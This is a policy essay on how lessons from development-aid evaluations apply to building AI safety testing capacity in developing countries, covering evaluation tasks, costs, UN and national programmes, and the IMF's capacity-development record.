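# Lessons from development aid evaluations for building AI safety evaluation capacity abroad

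## What AI evaluation capacity is and how aid for it is judged

AI evaluation means testing an AI model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. A country has evaluation capacity when its own people and organisations can run these tests, keep running them, and get someone to act on the results. Companies and public bodies in a few rich countries developed most of the methods, largely in English, but some of the biggest markets for AI products are elsewhere. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, ranks India and Brazil second and third in ChatGPT use, after the United States.

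Governments, the United Nations and private funders now propose to help countries without AI testing bodies build them. Development agencies have done similar work since the 1950s, trying to strengthen public institutions abroad, and have paid evaluators to assess the results.

### The work of testing AI

Six tasks make up the work, and they differ a good deal in price and in the permissions they require.

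New evaluators usually start with a standard benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that they give to a model and score with software, often using a second language model as the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, explains how to run such tests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and expects new outside evaluators to begin with them. The evaluator decides what the test is for and exactly which ability it should measure, then chooses from the public benchmarks, many of which are included in software such as Inspect and Moonshot. Some benchmarks have become less informative because the leading models all score about the same (saturation) or because the questions appeared in models' training data (contamination).

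The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator adjusts prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can, because a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak. Someone also has to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones, keep logs and look for bugs. A person who has learned only to start the software will produce results that mean very little, but a competent engineer who knows some statistics can learn to do all of this.

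The cost of an evaluation depends on its scale. Dias reports that HELM, a large Stanford exercise that measured 30 models on 42 scenarios, required about 17 million queries, $38,001 in fees to use closed models through their commercial interfaces, and an estimated 19,500 hours on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) for the open ones. A new evaluation body does not need to test 30 models at once, and HELM dates from 2022, so these figures are more useful for seeing what the money is spent on than for estimating startup costs. Dias puts the cost of renting processors from Google's cloud at roughly $500 to $64,000 a month.

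Adapting tests to local languages takes less hardware but far more people. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) checks models for prejudice about age, gender, race, religion and several other traits, but not caste, which is a large omission in India. Before running their first experiment, evaluators there went through the question templates by hand, dropping some, altering others and writing new ones. They hired annotators to judge whether each template made sense in India, and devised new metrics. They also machine-translated the set into seven Indian languages, in a country with 22 official ones, and had human translators check the results. Members of the Network agree that this sort of work matters. They noted in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), that safeguards may behave differently across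 languages and cultures.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers attack a model by trying to get it to break its safety rules (jailbreaking) or by hiding instructions in material it will read (prompt injection). The Network's shared written guidance covers the easiest part of evaluation and leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents that act over many steps, assessments by subject experts, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful.

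Access to models is the harder problem. A tester using a public interface sees only the model's outputs and cannot inspect its internals or try the version from before safety training. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that such limited access, which companies had offered voluntarily, might not be enough for a thorough evaluation. By September 2026, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. It is unclear whether a small testing unit in Nairobi or Dhaka would get the same terms as one in London. Testers don't need a company's permission to examine open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they do need to obtain the processors to run them.

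In an AI audit, someone other than the developer or user examines whether an AI system or organisation meets stated requirements. Auditors usually examine a product already in use, which combines a model with a database, filters and sometimes tools that let it act. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of fabrication. A model alone may invent a historical fact, whereas a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy or process the wrong refund. To catch such errors, evaluators need to access the system as its users do, build isolated copies of its tools, and handle confidential data safely. They also need people who know the relevant trade and the law that governs it.

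Local data protection rules can make AI safety harder to assess. To comply with them, AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to use federated learning (which leaves data on the devices that hold them) and blockchain cryptography. Dias reports that simple anonymisation could have protected privacy equally well for a fraction of the cost.

Tracking incidents means collecting reports of harm after release and working out what went wrong. The Singapore AI Safety Institute considers monitoring after deployment essential, since a system's behaviour may shift as its users and its connections to other software change. The main difficulty for a national body is getting evidence. American privacy law forbids US companies to give foreign authorities the contents of personal communications, even anonymised, without a treaty or special agreement between the two governments. An investigator in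 a country without such an agreement may have no lawful way to read relevant records, even if they know the records exist.

Then somebody has to act on the results by refusing to buy a product, ordering a fix or imposing a fine. This requires a legal basis rather than computing power, and most developing countries have not yet adopted AI-specific rules that require testing. It may also require resisting foreign pressure. The EU's AI Act drew tariff threats from abroad, and Dias argues that countries dependent on foreign aid would find such pressure much harder to withstand.

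The needs of the six tasks compare roughly as follows.

| Task | Staff | Computing power | Model access | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running standard benchmarks | Engineers with statistics | Low to high, by number and size of models | Public interface or downloaded weights | Little beyond the provider's terms of use |
| Adapting tests to local languages | Annotators, translators, social scientists, an engineer | Low to moderate | Public interface or downloaded weights | Lawful use of local data |
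| Adversarial testing | Security specialists, subject experts | Moderate, more for agents | Public interface at least, internals if possible | Company consent or a power to compel, and clearance for security-sensitive tests |
| Auditing systems in use | Subject experts, lawyers, engineers | Usually low | The whole product, with its tools, filters and logs | A right to documents and to handle personal data |
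| Tracking incidents | Investigators, data analysts | Low | Operators' logs and records | A duty on operators to report, and agreements for data held abroad |
| Acting on results | Officials, lawyers | None | None | Power to set conditions, fine or withdraw, or a buyer's power to refuse |

Many of the 20 practitioners whom Dias interviewed in Asia, Africa and Latin America named a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. They are surely right about large benchmark runs, since only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI. But donated chips would do almost nothing for the bottom half of the table, where the shortages are of people and law. Skilled professionals are hard to find, and also hard to keep because they leave for better pay in richer countries.

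Money is short everywhere. Initial allocations for AI trust and safety were about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, while 2025 allocations for safety institutes were $82 million in the US, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. The budgets may not cover the same work, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something.

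### AI safety institutes and their network

The bodies in that budget comparison are AI safety institutes, state-backed technical organisations that test advanced AI and advise government, usually without the power to regulate. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore set up early ones. *AI Safety Institutes* lists three functions for them: evaluating AI systems, doing or sponsoring basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which does similar technical work through a safety unit but is also a regulator that can request information from model providers and penalise them. Even well-funded institutes struggle to compete with AI companies for staff, and the British one opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent.

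Governments announced a network of these institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and established it that November. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the name change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

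Kenya is the Network's only African member. It is also the only developing country by Dias's count, although India and China each have a dedicated institute or agency. Members exchange methods, and some have run joint testing exercises. Countries outside the Network can read its published guidance but have no say in what it covers. Members also openly pursue their own interests. The American centre that takes part will use the discussions to advocate for US interests, according to NIST (2026), its parent agency.

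### Technical assistance and capacity development

Technical assistance is help given as expertise, such as advisers, training and studies, instead of money or goods. Capacity development is the effort to make people and organisations able to do a job and keep doing it, including by changing the rules they work under. Donors often fund technical assistance but report it as capacity development.

Suppose a health ministry in a partner country (one that receives aid) has bought a chatbot that gives medical advice in the main local language, and wants to know whether the advice is safe. A donor sends a consultant, who tests the chatbot for a month and writes a good report. This is technical assistance, and it may be very useful, but when the vendor updates the chatbot, the ministry still can't test it. If the donor had instead paid for a year of computing time while the ministry's staff learned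 to run the tests, the aid would have been financial, and the ministry's capacity might have grown. The OECD's *The Challenge of Capacity Development* (2006), which reviewed four decades of aid, draws the same distinction between assistance and capacity. It also prefers "capacity development" to the older term "capacity building", because "building" suggests starting from nothing with a finished plan, which did not match experience.

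The OECD's framework has three levels, all of which the ministry would need.

The individual level covers the skills of particular people. Two of the ministry's engineers learn to write test questions with local doctors, run the tests and interpret the results. A training course can teach much of this, which is one reason donors like training courses.

The organisational level is the unit where the engineers work. It needs a budget line for computing time, a procedure for submitting every new version of the chatbot for testing, a manager who reads the findings, and salaries high enough to keep the engineers from leaving for a bank. *Capacity Development Literature Review* (Christoplos, Engstrand and Liljelund Hedqvist, 2014), a study for the Swedish aid agency Sida, reiterates that pay, staffing and retention decide whether a capacity programme is realistic.

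The institutional level, which the OECD calls the "enabling environment", is everything around the unit that shapes its incentives. It includes whether procurement law lets the ministry demand access from the vendor and reject a product that fails, whether the unit can lawfully use patients' questions as test material, and whether anyone will publish a bad result if the chatbot's seller is related to the minister. If these conditions are poor, even very well-trained engineers would achieve little, and more training would not improve the conditions.

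Donors have spent heavily on the capacity of individuals. In the years before the OECD review, about a quarter of all aid, more than $15 billion a year, went on technical co-operation, most of it supposedly to build capacity. Some countries did well, but in many others the review found little lasting capacity. It ranked capacity among the areas where aid had achieved least, behind infrastructure and child health. It attributed much of this to the habit of treating capacity building as a transfer of knowledge or organisational models from North to South, with too little regard for politics or for ownership, meaning the degree to which the partner country chooses, directs and is committed to what the assistance does.

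### How evaluators judge aid

Such verdicts rest on a common set of criteria. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a forum of donor governments, set out five in 1991, then revised them and added a sixth, coherence, in *Evaluation Criteria* (2019). Evaluators in fields well beyond aid now use them.

Relevance is whether the programme is doing the right things, given the needs of the people it serves and the country's priorities. For example, the health ministry may have needed nurses more than a chatbot tester. Coherence is how well the programme fits with other work under way, since a second donor may be funding a rival testing unit at the communications regulator. Effectiveness is whether the programme met its objectives, such as enabling the unit to test each new version within a month. Efficiency is whether it did so economically and on time, compared with feasible alternatives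 such as paying the consultant again. Impact is the larger difference the programme makes, good or bad, intended or not, such as fewer patients harmed by wrong advice. Sustainability is whether the net benefits continue, or are likely to.

The distinction between effectiveness and impact matters a lot here because a testing unit can meet every objective in its project document without preventing a single injury. The choice of beneficiary can make the effect on the public even harder to see. *Understanding the six criteria*, the OECD's guidance for people who apply the definitions, gives the example of a project to strengthen a national audit office. It treats the audit staff as the primary beneficiaries and leaves the public's gains until later in the analysis. By that logic, a programme for AI testers could be rated highly for relevance because the testers found it useful. The rule is defensible,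 since nobody can trace a workshop's effects to a particular patient, but readers of evaluations should know about it.

The OECD also warns against applying all six criteria mechanically. People it consulted complained that evaluations tried to cover too many questions, with too little thought about their purpose.

### Why capacity is hard to measure

Part of the difficulty is that "capacity" is such a broad term. The OECD defines it as the ability of people, organisations and society to manage their affairs successfully. Christoplos and colleagues found the topic "amorphous", and cite a complaint in an earlier report that if capacity means everything, it gives managers no guidance on what to do or leave alone. The OECD recommends asking "capacity for what?" at the outset. For AI, the six tasks offer an answer. They let an evaluator investigate whether the unit can audit a hiring tool in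 use, instead of whether the country has AI governance capacity, which is too broad a question to investigate.

Capacity is also the potential to perform, but evaluators mostly see performance itself. The OECD compares capacity to a car's engine and brakes, and performance to the safe journey they make possible. A testing unit may have published nothing because it is incapable or because it is waiting for a vendor to grant access. If a unit has published a good report, a foreign adviser may have written it.

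Evaluators of capacity-building aid count what they can, such as people trained, although these counts are weak evidence of a working institution. Christoplos and colleagues describe an ongoing disagreement about how to fix this. One camp wants stricter results frameworks because "capacity" has been such a vague term. The other thinks that institutional change is too unpredictable for targets set in advance, and that short-term targets shift effort from slow reform to work that shows up in progress reports. The Network cautions AI testers about a similar problem, that once they automate grading, they may drift towards measuring what a machine can score rather than what they wanted to know.

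Assigning credit is even harder. To say that a donor caused an improvement, an evaluator has to know what would have happened without the donor, and a country has only one health ministry, with no second one for comparison. Over the same years the government may have changed, wages may have risen, another donor may have trained the same engineers, and reforms may already have been under way when the project began. Current doctrine, which donors and partner countries agreed in the Paris Declaration of 2005, is that partner countries should lead capacity development and donors should support it. If a programme follows that advice well, most of the credit belongs to the country, and the donor's share is harder to identify.

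The last difficulty is that evaluators who judge sustainability in a project's closing month can only forecast it, which the OECD's definition permits. Checking the forecast requires a return visit years later. Christoplos and colleagues wrote that one of the major gaps in knowledge was what happened to new procedures, computer systems and trained staff after projects ended. A testing unit would need a return visit sooner than most projects, because its tests become outdated as models improve.

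Because the evidence is so patchy, people who know the field still disagree about what outsiders should do, and most take one of four views. Some would send advisers and trainers and pair new testing bodies with established ones, because they think people learn skills through long contact with those who have them. Others would have local teams choose a problem that matters to them and learn by trying to fix it in short cycles, with outsiders supporting them. A third group would have countries share their testing and rely on assessments by regulators they trust, so that each needs only a modest capacity of its own. Sceptics of donor funding think the money itself does harm, because an institution that depends on it comes to serve the donor's agenda and may collapse when the grant ends. They would have outsiders pay for little or none of this work.

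## What governments, the UN and donors are building

Most of the programmes these four camps would argue over are still plans. The largest sums under discussion would pay for computing power, data and skills, so that more countries can use AI. Money for testing AI is much harder to find. The bodies closest to doing such tests are small: a standards authority in Eswatini, an alliance of research organisations formed in New Delhi, and a safety institute in India.

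### The Global Fund for AI

The biggest proposal comes from the UN. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions. His reply, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

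The UN assigns countries to tiers based on their computing power, data, workforce, international links, national strategy and digital economy. It does not consider whether anyone there can test an AI system. Tier 0 countries ("AI nascent") have little expertise, few usable datasets, unreliable power and internet connections, and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries ("AI experimenters") have some computers in universities or ministries and are running pilots in fields such as health and farming. Tier 2 countries ("AI ready") have national data centres and a growing private sector, and tier 3 countries ("AI-enabled") use AI widely across the economy. Tier 4 countries ("AI developers") train large models themselves.

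To leave tier 0, a country needs what the UN calls a "minimum irreducible capacity", which consists of skills, computing power, data, reusable models, a national strategy and some international collaboration. The country should also set up a national AI centre to manage shared resources, lead training and take part in talks on standards. Laws on discrimination, privacy and accountability come later, in the move from tier 2 to tier 3.

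That order makes sense for a country that builds its own AI, since at first it has little to oversee, but it is a poor fit for countries that import AI. People in a tier 0 country can use the same foreign chatbots as everyone else, and a clinic there can buy one long before the country has a data centre. The UN expects the minimum capacity to give regulators enough knowledge to write sensible rules. A national AI centre could also hire testers, though this is not part of the plan.

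The Global Fund for AI would pay to move countries from tier 0 to tier 1, with a first group moving up in two to four years. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions, mainly from governments and foundations. A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide it, independent panels would assess proposals, and the Fund would close once it had met its goals. In February 2026, Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, the top of that range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He also spoke of skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems".

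The UN expects most of the neediest countries to be among the 92 that it classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. If $3 billion were split evenly among all 92, each would have about $33 million to spend over several years on computers, datasets, training and a strategy. Canada set aside about as much over five years for its safety institute alone.

Some of the spending could help testers indirectly. Shared processors can run benchmarks, and good data in local languages can supply test questions, as long as developers do not train on those questions.

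The UN has also looked for money beyond the usual donors. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Raising the AI fund's initial target of $3 billion in a year this way would require $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher. The UN's precedent is Unitaid, a global health agency financed partly by a charge on airline tickets. Passengers had to pay that charge, but in the nearly two decades since 2006 it had raised a little over $2.5 billion, less than the AI fund's initial target.

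One option is to release grants as countries reach agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The milestones would need to be chosen carefully. The UN recommends an annual report on changes in "AI capability and usage" and their effects on development, but if a milestone required higher usage, a testing unit could appear to fail when it did its best work, such as persuading a ministry not to buy an unsafe product.

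There is little sign that donors have pledged money. UN News mentioned no contributions when it reported the target. Nine months later, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which republishes a UN News report, still described the Fund as Guterres's proposal. Donors may have made promises in private, but Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have no obligation to pursue the idea.

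The UN's record with an existing fund suggests how hard the fundraising will be. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which dates from 2023, takes money from governments and foundations for several kinds of digital work. By March 2026 it had $8.6 million in commitments, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The AI target is about 350 times that amount. The fund's AI part supports a UN scientific panel and an annual intergovernmental meeting, including travel for delegates from developing countries, but does not build national testing bodies.

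Other donors have also announced AI programmes. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). The UN's financing report was generally sceptical of such announcements, several of which named no clear source of money. It also warned that competing funds would duplicate each other's administration and produce many pilots that nobody expands. These complaints are fair, and the Global Fund now lacks a clear source of money too.

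### The Geneva network and the UN meetings

Besides the Fund, the UN suggested a channel for advice, training, data and other help in kind. The AI Capacity Development Network (AICDN), which opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with UN support, does roughly that. It covers 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). The number of countries may be a little lower, since the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) counts "19 countries and organizations" together. Institutions from Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia were among the signatories at the launch.

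JKUAT, a Kenyan member university, says the network runs on in-kind contributions from universities, governments, companies and development partners. Members will cooperate on professional training, collections of models and examples of their use, shared computing, datasets, policy, and "responsible and ethical AI implementation". The list does not mention testing, though it could fit under the last item. In-kind help, such as a lecturer lent for a fortnight or some spare processor time, is also a poor match for testing because testers need a salary every month.

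The network also plans policy blueprints for national AI centres. These may be its most influential product, because a blueprint that included a testing unit could reach many governments at almost no cost. It is less clear whether a government that copied the blueprint would get a unit that works.

The day after the launch, governments opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva. It drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. In their summary, the co-chairs called for countries to build "capacity, not access alone" (UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*) and noted demands for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions.

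A co-chairs' summary records what participants said but doesn't commit anyone to funding. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had asked for commitments with financing and measurable progress attached in its statement to the meeting, *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). Costa Rica made the most practical proposal for testers, described in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Under it, willing countries would agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

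Testing gained prominence at the UN in November, when its 40-member scientific panel on AI published a brief that treats the ability to evaluate and govern AI as part of a country's capacity. The panel noted that safety protections are easier to get around in some languages with little training data, and recommended test sets written with native speakers, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. It also found that investment is scarcest in data and data governance, even though countries can reuse these more than anything else they pay for, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This finding is a useful corrective to the UN's own fundraising, which emphasizes computing power.

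The next day, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called for talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for every country to apply these. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to develop the framework within a year. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (roughly, developing countries). Participants also wanted stronger institutions, but their most specific request was for shared regional pools of GPUs.

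Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, instead called for a condition of sale that would let a buyer country cut off a company's models in an emergency. It's a good idea, and quite cheap. But a government can use this power sensibly only if someone can tell it when a model has become dangerous, and these programmes leave out the staff needed to do that.

### National bodies

Eswatini, in southern Africa, has the most explicit plan for a testing laboratory. On 27 October 2026, its standards authority, ESWASA, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with AICE Africa, the Kenyan organisation that had earlier struggled with data protection rules. ESWASA leads and coordinates the work, while AICE Africa provides AI expertise and passes on its skills. The centre is meant to assess, govern and eventually certify AI systems so that Africa relies less on institutions elsewhere,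 according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

The centre will begin with ESWASA's own operations. Its first big product is EswasaOne, an AI platform with a conversational interface that will handle standards information, certification and inspections. Professional training and services to industry will come later. A still-proposed laboratory would test systems against international standards while taking account of African languages and social conditions. The centre will not certify systems until it has qualified people, validated methods and accreditation.

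A sceptic would say that the safety centre has started as an office software project. A kinder reading is that a standards body that has installed and run an AI system will know far better what to ask about other people's systems, and that the partners deserve credit for refusing to promise certificates they cannot yet justify. EswasaOne would also make a good first test case. The launch report names neither a funder nor a budget, so it is hard to judge whether the laboratory will follow.

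Rwanda's government approved a National AI Agency in June 2026, the country's first institution devoted entirely to AI (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026). The approval alone does not determine whether the agency will promote, regulate or test AI.

Kenya has a seat in the international network of safety institutes but does not seem to have an institute of its own. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes Kenya's arrangements in mid-2026 at some length without mentioning one. The Cabinet set up a committee on AI in June to coordinate policy across ministries. A draft policy proposes a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat and technical working groups, and an AI Bill would give some of the rules legal force. All of these arrangements are for making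 policy, and much of this exists only in draft.

Kenya's national AI hub, AICEX-Africa, opened at JKUAT in December 2025 and represents the country in the AICDN. Its aims are education, research, policy support and cooperation with industry. It has engineers and students nearby and could build a testing team, but nobody has given it that job.

Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, appears in several of these accounts. He inaugurated AICEX-Africa and spoke at the launch of the New Delhi network, and AICEX-Africa's director signed the AICDN agreement on behalf of both Thigo's office and the university. This hints at a problem of absorptive capacity, meaning how much assistance an organisation can put to use at once. Each network a small office joins takes time its staff could spend on other work.

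India is better placed. It has a dedicated AI safety institute, and its initial funding of about $2 million for AI trust and safety is the only sum in this group of countries that plausibly pays for testers, although it is unclear how much reaches them. Even the full amount is very little for a country with so many languages. Abhishek Singh, a leader of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said in February 2026 that only some Indian institutions had the relevant expertise and that the country lacked benchmarks for how models perform in its languages.

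### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Singh was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, whose work is closer to AI evaluation than anything else described here. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have safety institutes soon, and that independent organisations can fill part of the gap because they see how people use AI products. Some researchers have instead proposed pooling effort in a single African AI safety institute.

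Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year. Members will build multilingual benchmarks, classify gender-related harms to improve incident tracking, and write guidance for governments that buy AI. They will also develop evaluation methods, focusing first on AI's effects on jobs, and assess whether AI tools in health care meet clinicians' needs. The buying guidance deserves particular attention because a government without an AI law can still refuse to buy a product that fails a test.

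Such testing might catch problems like one described by Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. An evaluator in London would be unlikely to think of testing for that. But the amount of such work is daunting. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said the hub covers 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages.

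The network has the IndiaAI Mission's backing, and Microsoft offered infrastructure investment and data, but the launch did not include a budget figure. Research groups also cannot force a company to open its systems or fix a fault, and Amir Banifatemi of the technology firm Cognizant said that companies currently face no penalty for being unsafe. The network may therefore become good at finding problems well before any government is ready to act on them.

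Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, worried that too many AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and called for them to coordinate. India and Kenya, at least, already have institutions in several such networks.

### Chinese-supported centres

China is active in much of this, mostly through training and institutional links. The Fudan University centre that describes the Geneva network also planned the network's interim secretariat and drafted its operating rules. The centre opened in Shanghai in 2025 with strong support from the city government, and runs a visiting scholars programme, joint research and exchanges. According to the Shanghai government, the centre has also organised training in AI ethics and security governance, which is relevant to oversight but does not teach people how to run tests.

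At the end of November 2026, China and South Africa were preparing to set up a centre in South Africa to build AI skills and innovation capacity and deepen work with Chinese institutions, according to Whitehead's *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (2026). Mills reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026) that China's World AI Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries.

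Chinese help is attractive to a government that wants capacity soon because it is being organised while the UN's fund is still looking for donors. But China also makes many of the open-weight models that such a country might use, so a testing unit trained by Chinese institutions would sometimes have to judge Chinese products. Similarly, a unit trained by Microsoft or another American company offering help would sometimes have to judge that company's products.

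### Where the money for testers is

India's trust and safety allocation comes closest to an identified budget for testing staff. "None named" in the table means that the programme's published aims and launch reports list no sum for testers. A host institution may still pay a few testers from its general funds.

| Programme | Who pays | Who runs it | Main purpose | Budget for testing staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
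| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | Voluntary donors, none named | A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients | Computing, data, skills, strategies | None named |
| AICDN | Members and partners, in kind | Interim secretariat | Training, shared resources, policy blueprints | None named |
| Eswatini centre | Not named | ESWASA and AICE Africa | ESWASA's own systems, then training and testing | None named, laboratory only proposed |
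| Rwanda's National AI Agency | Unclear | Government | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kenya's AICEX-Africa | Not named | JKUAT | Education, research, policy support | None named |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Government | Government | AI safety | An unclear share of about $2 million |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Not named | Research and civil society groups | Benchmarks, evaluations, buying guidance | None named, though its projects require testers |
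| Fudan centre | Shanghai government, at least in part | Fudan University | Training, research, exchanges | None named |
| China–South Africa centre (planned) | Unclear | Unclear | Skills and innovation | Unclear |

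## The case for advisers, training and twinning

The money these programmes plan to spend on people is mostly for training. Few people know how to test an advanced AI model well, and most of them work for companies and institutes in a handful of rich countries, but they can teach others. A course can cover the routine work. Harder judgements, such as whether a test was set up well enough to reveal what a model can do, are easiest to learn by working beside someone who has made them many times.

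Without such help, a new testing unit would have to work these things out alone while the clinics, banks and ministries around it kept adopting chatbots. It would repeat mistakes that older institutes have already corrected, and models might well change faster than it learned. Supporters of technical assistance compare the unit to a new central bank, which few people would expect to work out monetary policy by itself. Their argument holds even if expertise isn't enough on its own, because officials can't make much use of a right to inspect a company's system if they don't understand what they find.

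### How the methods should work

A short course is the simplest method. The organisers find out which part of its job an agency can't do, and whether a lack of skill is the reason. They pick people whose work includes that task, teach them for a few days or weeks, and have them practise on realistic material. The trainees return to work and do the task differently, and in time the agency does its job better.

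A resident adviser works inside the partner agency for a year or more. At first the adviser does much of the work while a local colleague watches. Then they share it, then the colleague does it and the adviser checks it, and finally the adviser leaves. An adviser who is in the office every day can also deal with administrative obstacles that no course covers, such as an invoice for computing time that nobody has the authority to sign. The danger is that the adviser does the job alone under deadline pressure, a pattern that a joint Scandinavian evaluation of aid-funded experts criticised.

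Other experts come for a week or two with a narrow task, such as drafting a plan to test a chatbot for prompt injection. Colleagues at headquarters review the draft, answer questions after the expert has left, and prepare the next visit. Aid agencies call this support "backstopping". The next visit starts with a look at what the host agency has done since the last one. The agency gets a specialist it could never hire full time, and its own staff have to do the work between visits, if they have the time.

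In twinning, an agency forms a long partnership with one that does the same job in another country. A tester from Nairobi might spend three months in Singapore working on a real evaluation, and a Singaporean colleague might then go to Nairobi to help set up a similar one. Over several years the two agencies would get to know each other's staff, methods and problems, and the partnership could outlast any single adviser. The stronger agency carries most of the burden because it has to give up staff time, and AI safety institutes don't have much to spare.

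### The IMF's record

The International Monetary Fund uses all of these methods, so its record is a good source of evidence on how they work together. Besides lending to governments, the Fund spends about a third of its administrative budget helping its members learn to design and run economic and financial policy. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022) covers this work from 2012 to 2020, plus the first phase of the pandemic. It draws on country case studies by outside consultants, a survey, interviews with officials, earlier evaluations, and the Fund's own database of project ratings.

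The evaluators found the Fund's help "relevant, valued, and broadly effective". Recipients and donors thought its technical quality was excellent in the Fund's core fields, and that it had become better suited to countries' circumstances over the period. The evaluators also judged that it had helped members build stronger institutions and skills, on many topics and in very different countries. Their assessment was much more favorable than the OECD's 2006 assessment of capacity aid.

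Staffing explains part of the difference. The IMF employs its own experts instead of contracting the work out, and headquarters staff carefully check and support their fieldwork. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office credited this arrangement with keeping quality consistently high. A finance ministry gets advice that the institution stands behind, which is worth more than advice from a contractor hired by tender.

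The evaluators also praised the Fund for fitting its work to each country. Its country teams had taken on a bigger role in setting priorities with the authorities, and regional centres, which member countries help oversee, had made it easier to follow up on advice. The evaluators called country ownership the main factor in success. But they found that the Fund had done little to measure ownership or learn what produces it, so this conclusion comes more from experience than from analysis.

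There is little evidence on how well twinning works. The IMF's own reviews in 2013 and 2018 singled it out for expansion, and participants valued it highly, but it was still not widespread at the time of the evaluation. The IMF had also done little to compare the cost-effectiveness of its methods. Anyone who proposes twinning AI institutes can therefore point to satisfied participants in IMF twinning, but can't show that it works better than a resident adviser or a series of short visits for the same money.

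Much of the favourable evidence is opinion. The evaluators acknowledged that subjective assessments were very positive and that objective assessment was difficult. Recipients know things that outsiders don't, such as whether staff still use an adviser's forecasting model. But they also have reasons to be generous about help from an institution they may one day need to borrow from, and Fund staff have reasons to think well of their own work. Even the project ratings are less independent than they seem, since the evaluators wanted recipients more involved in setting objectives and judging progress.

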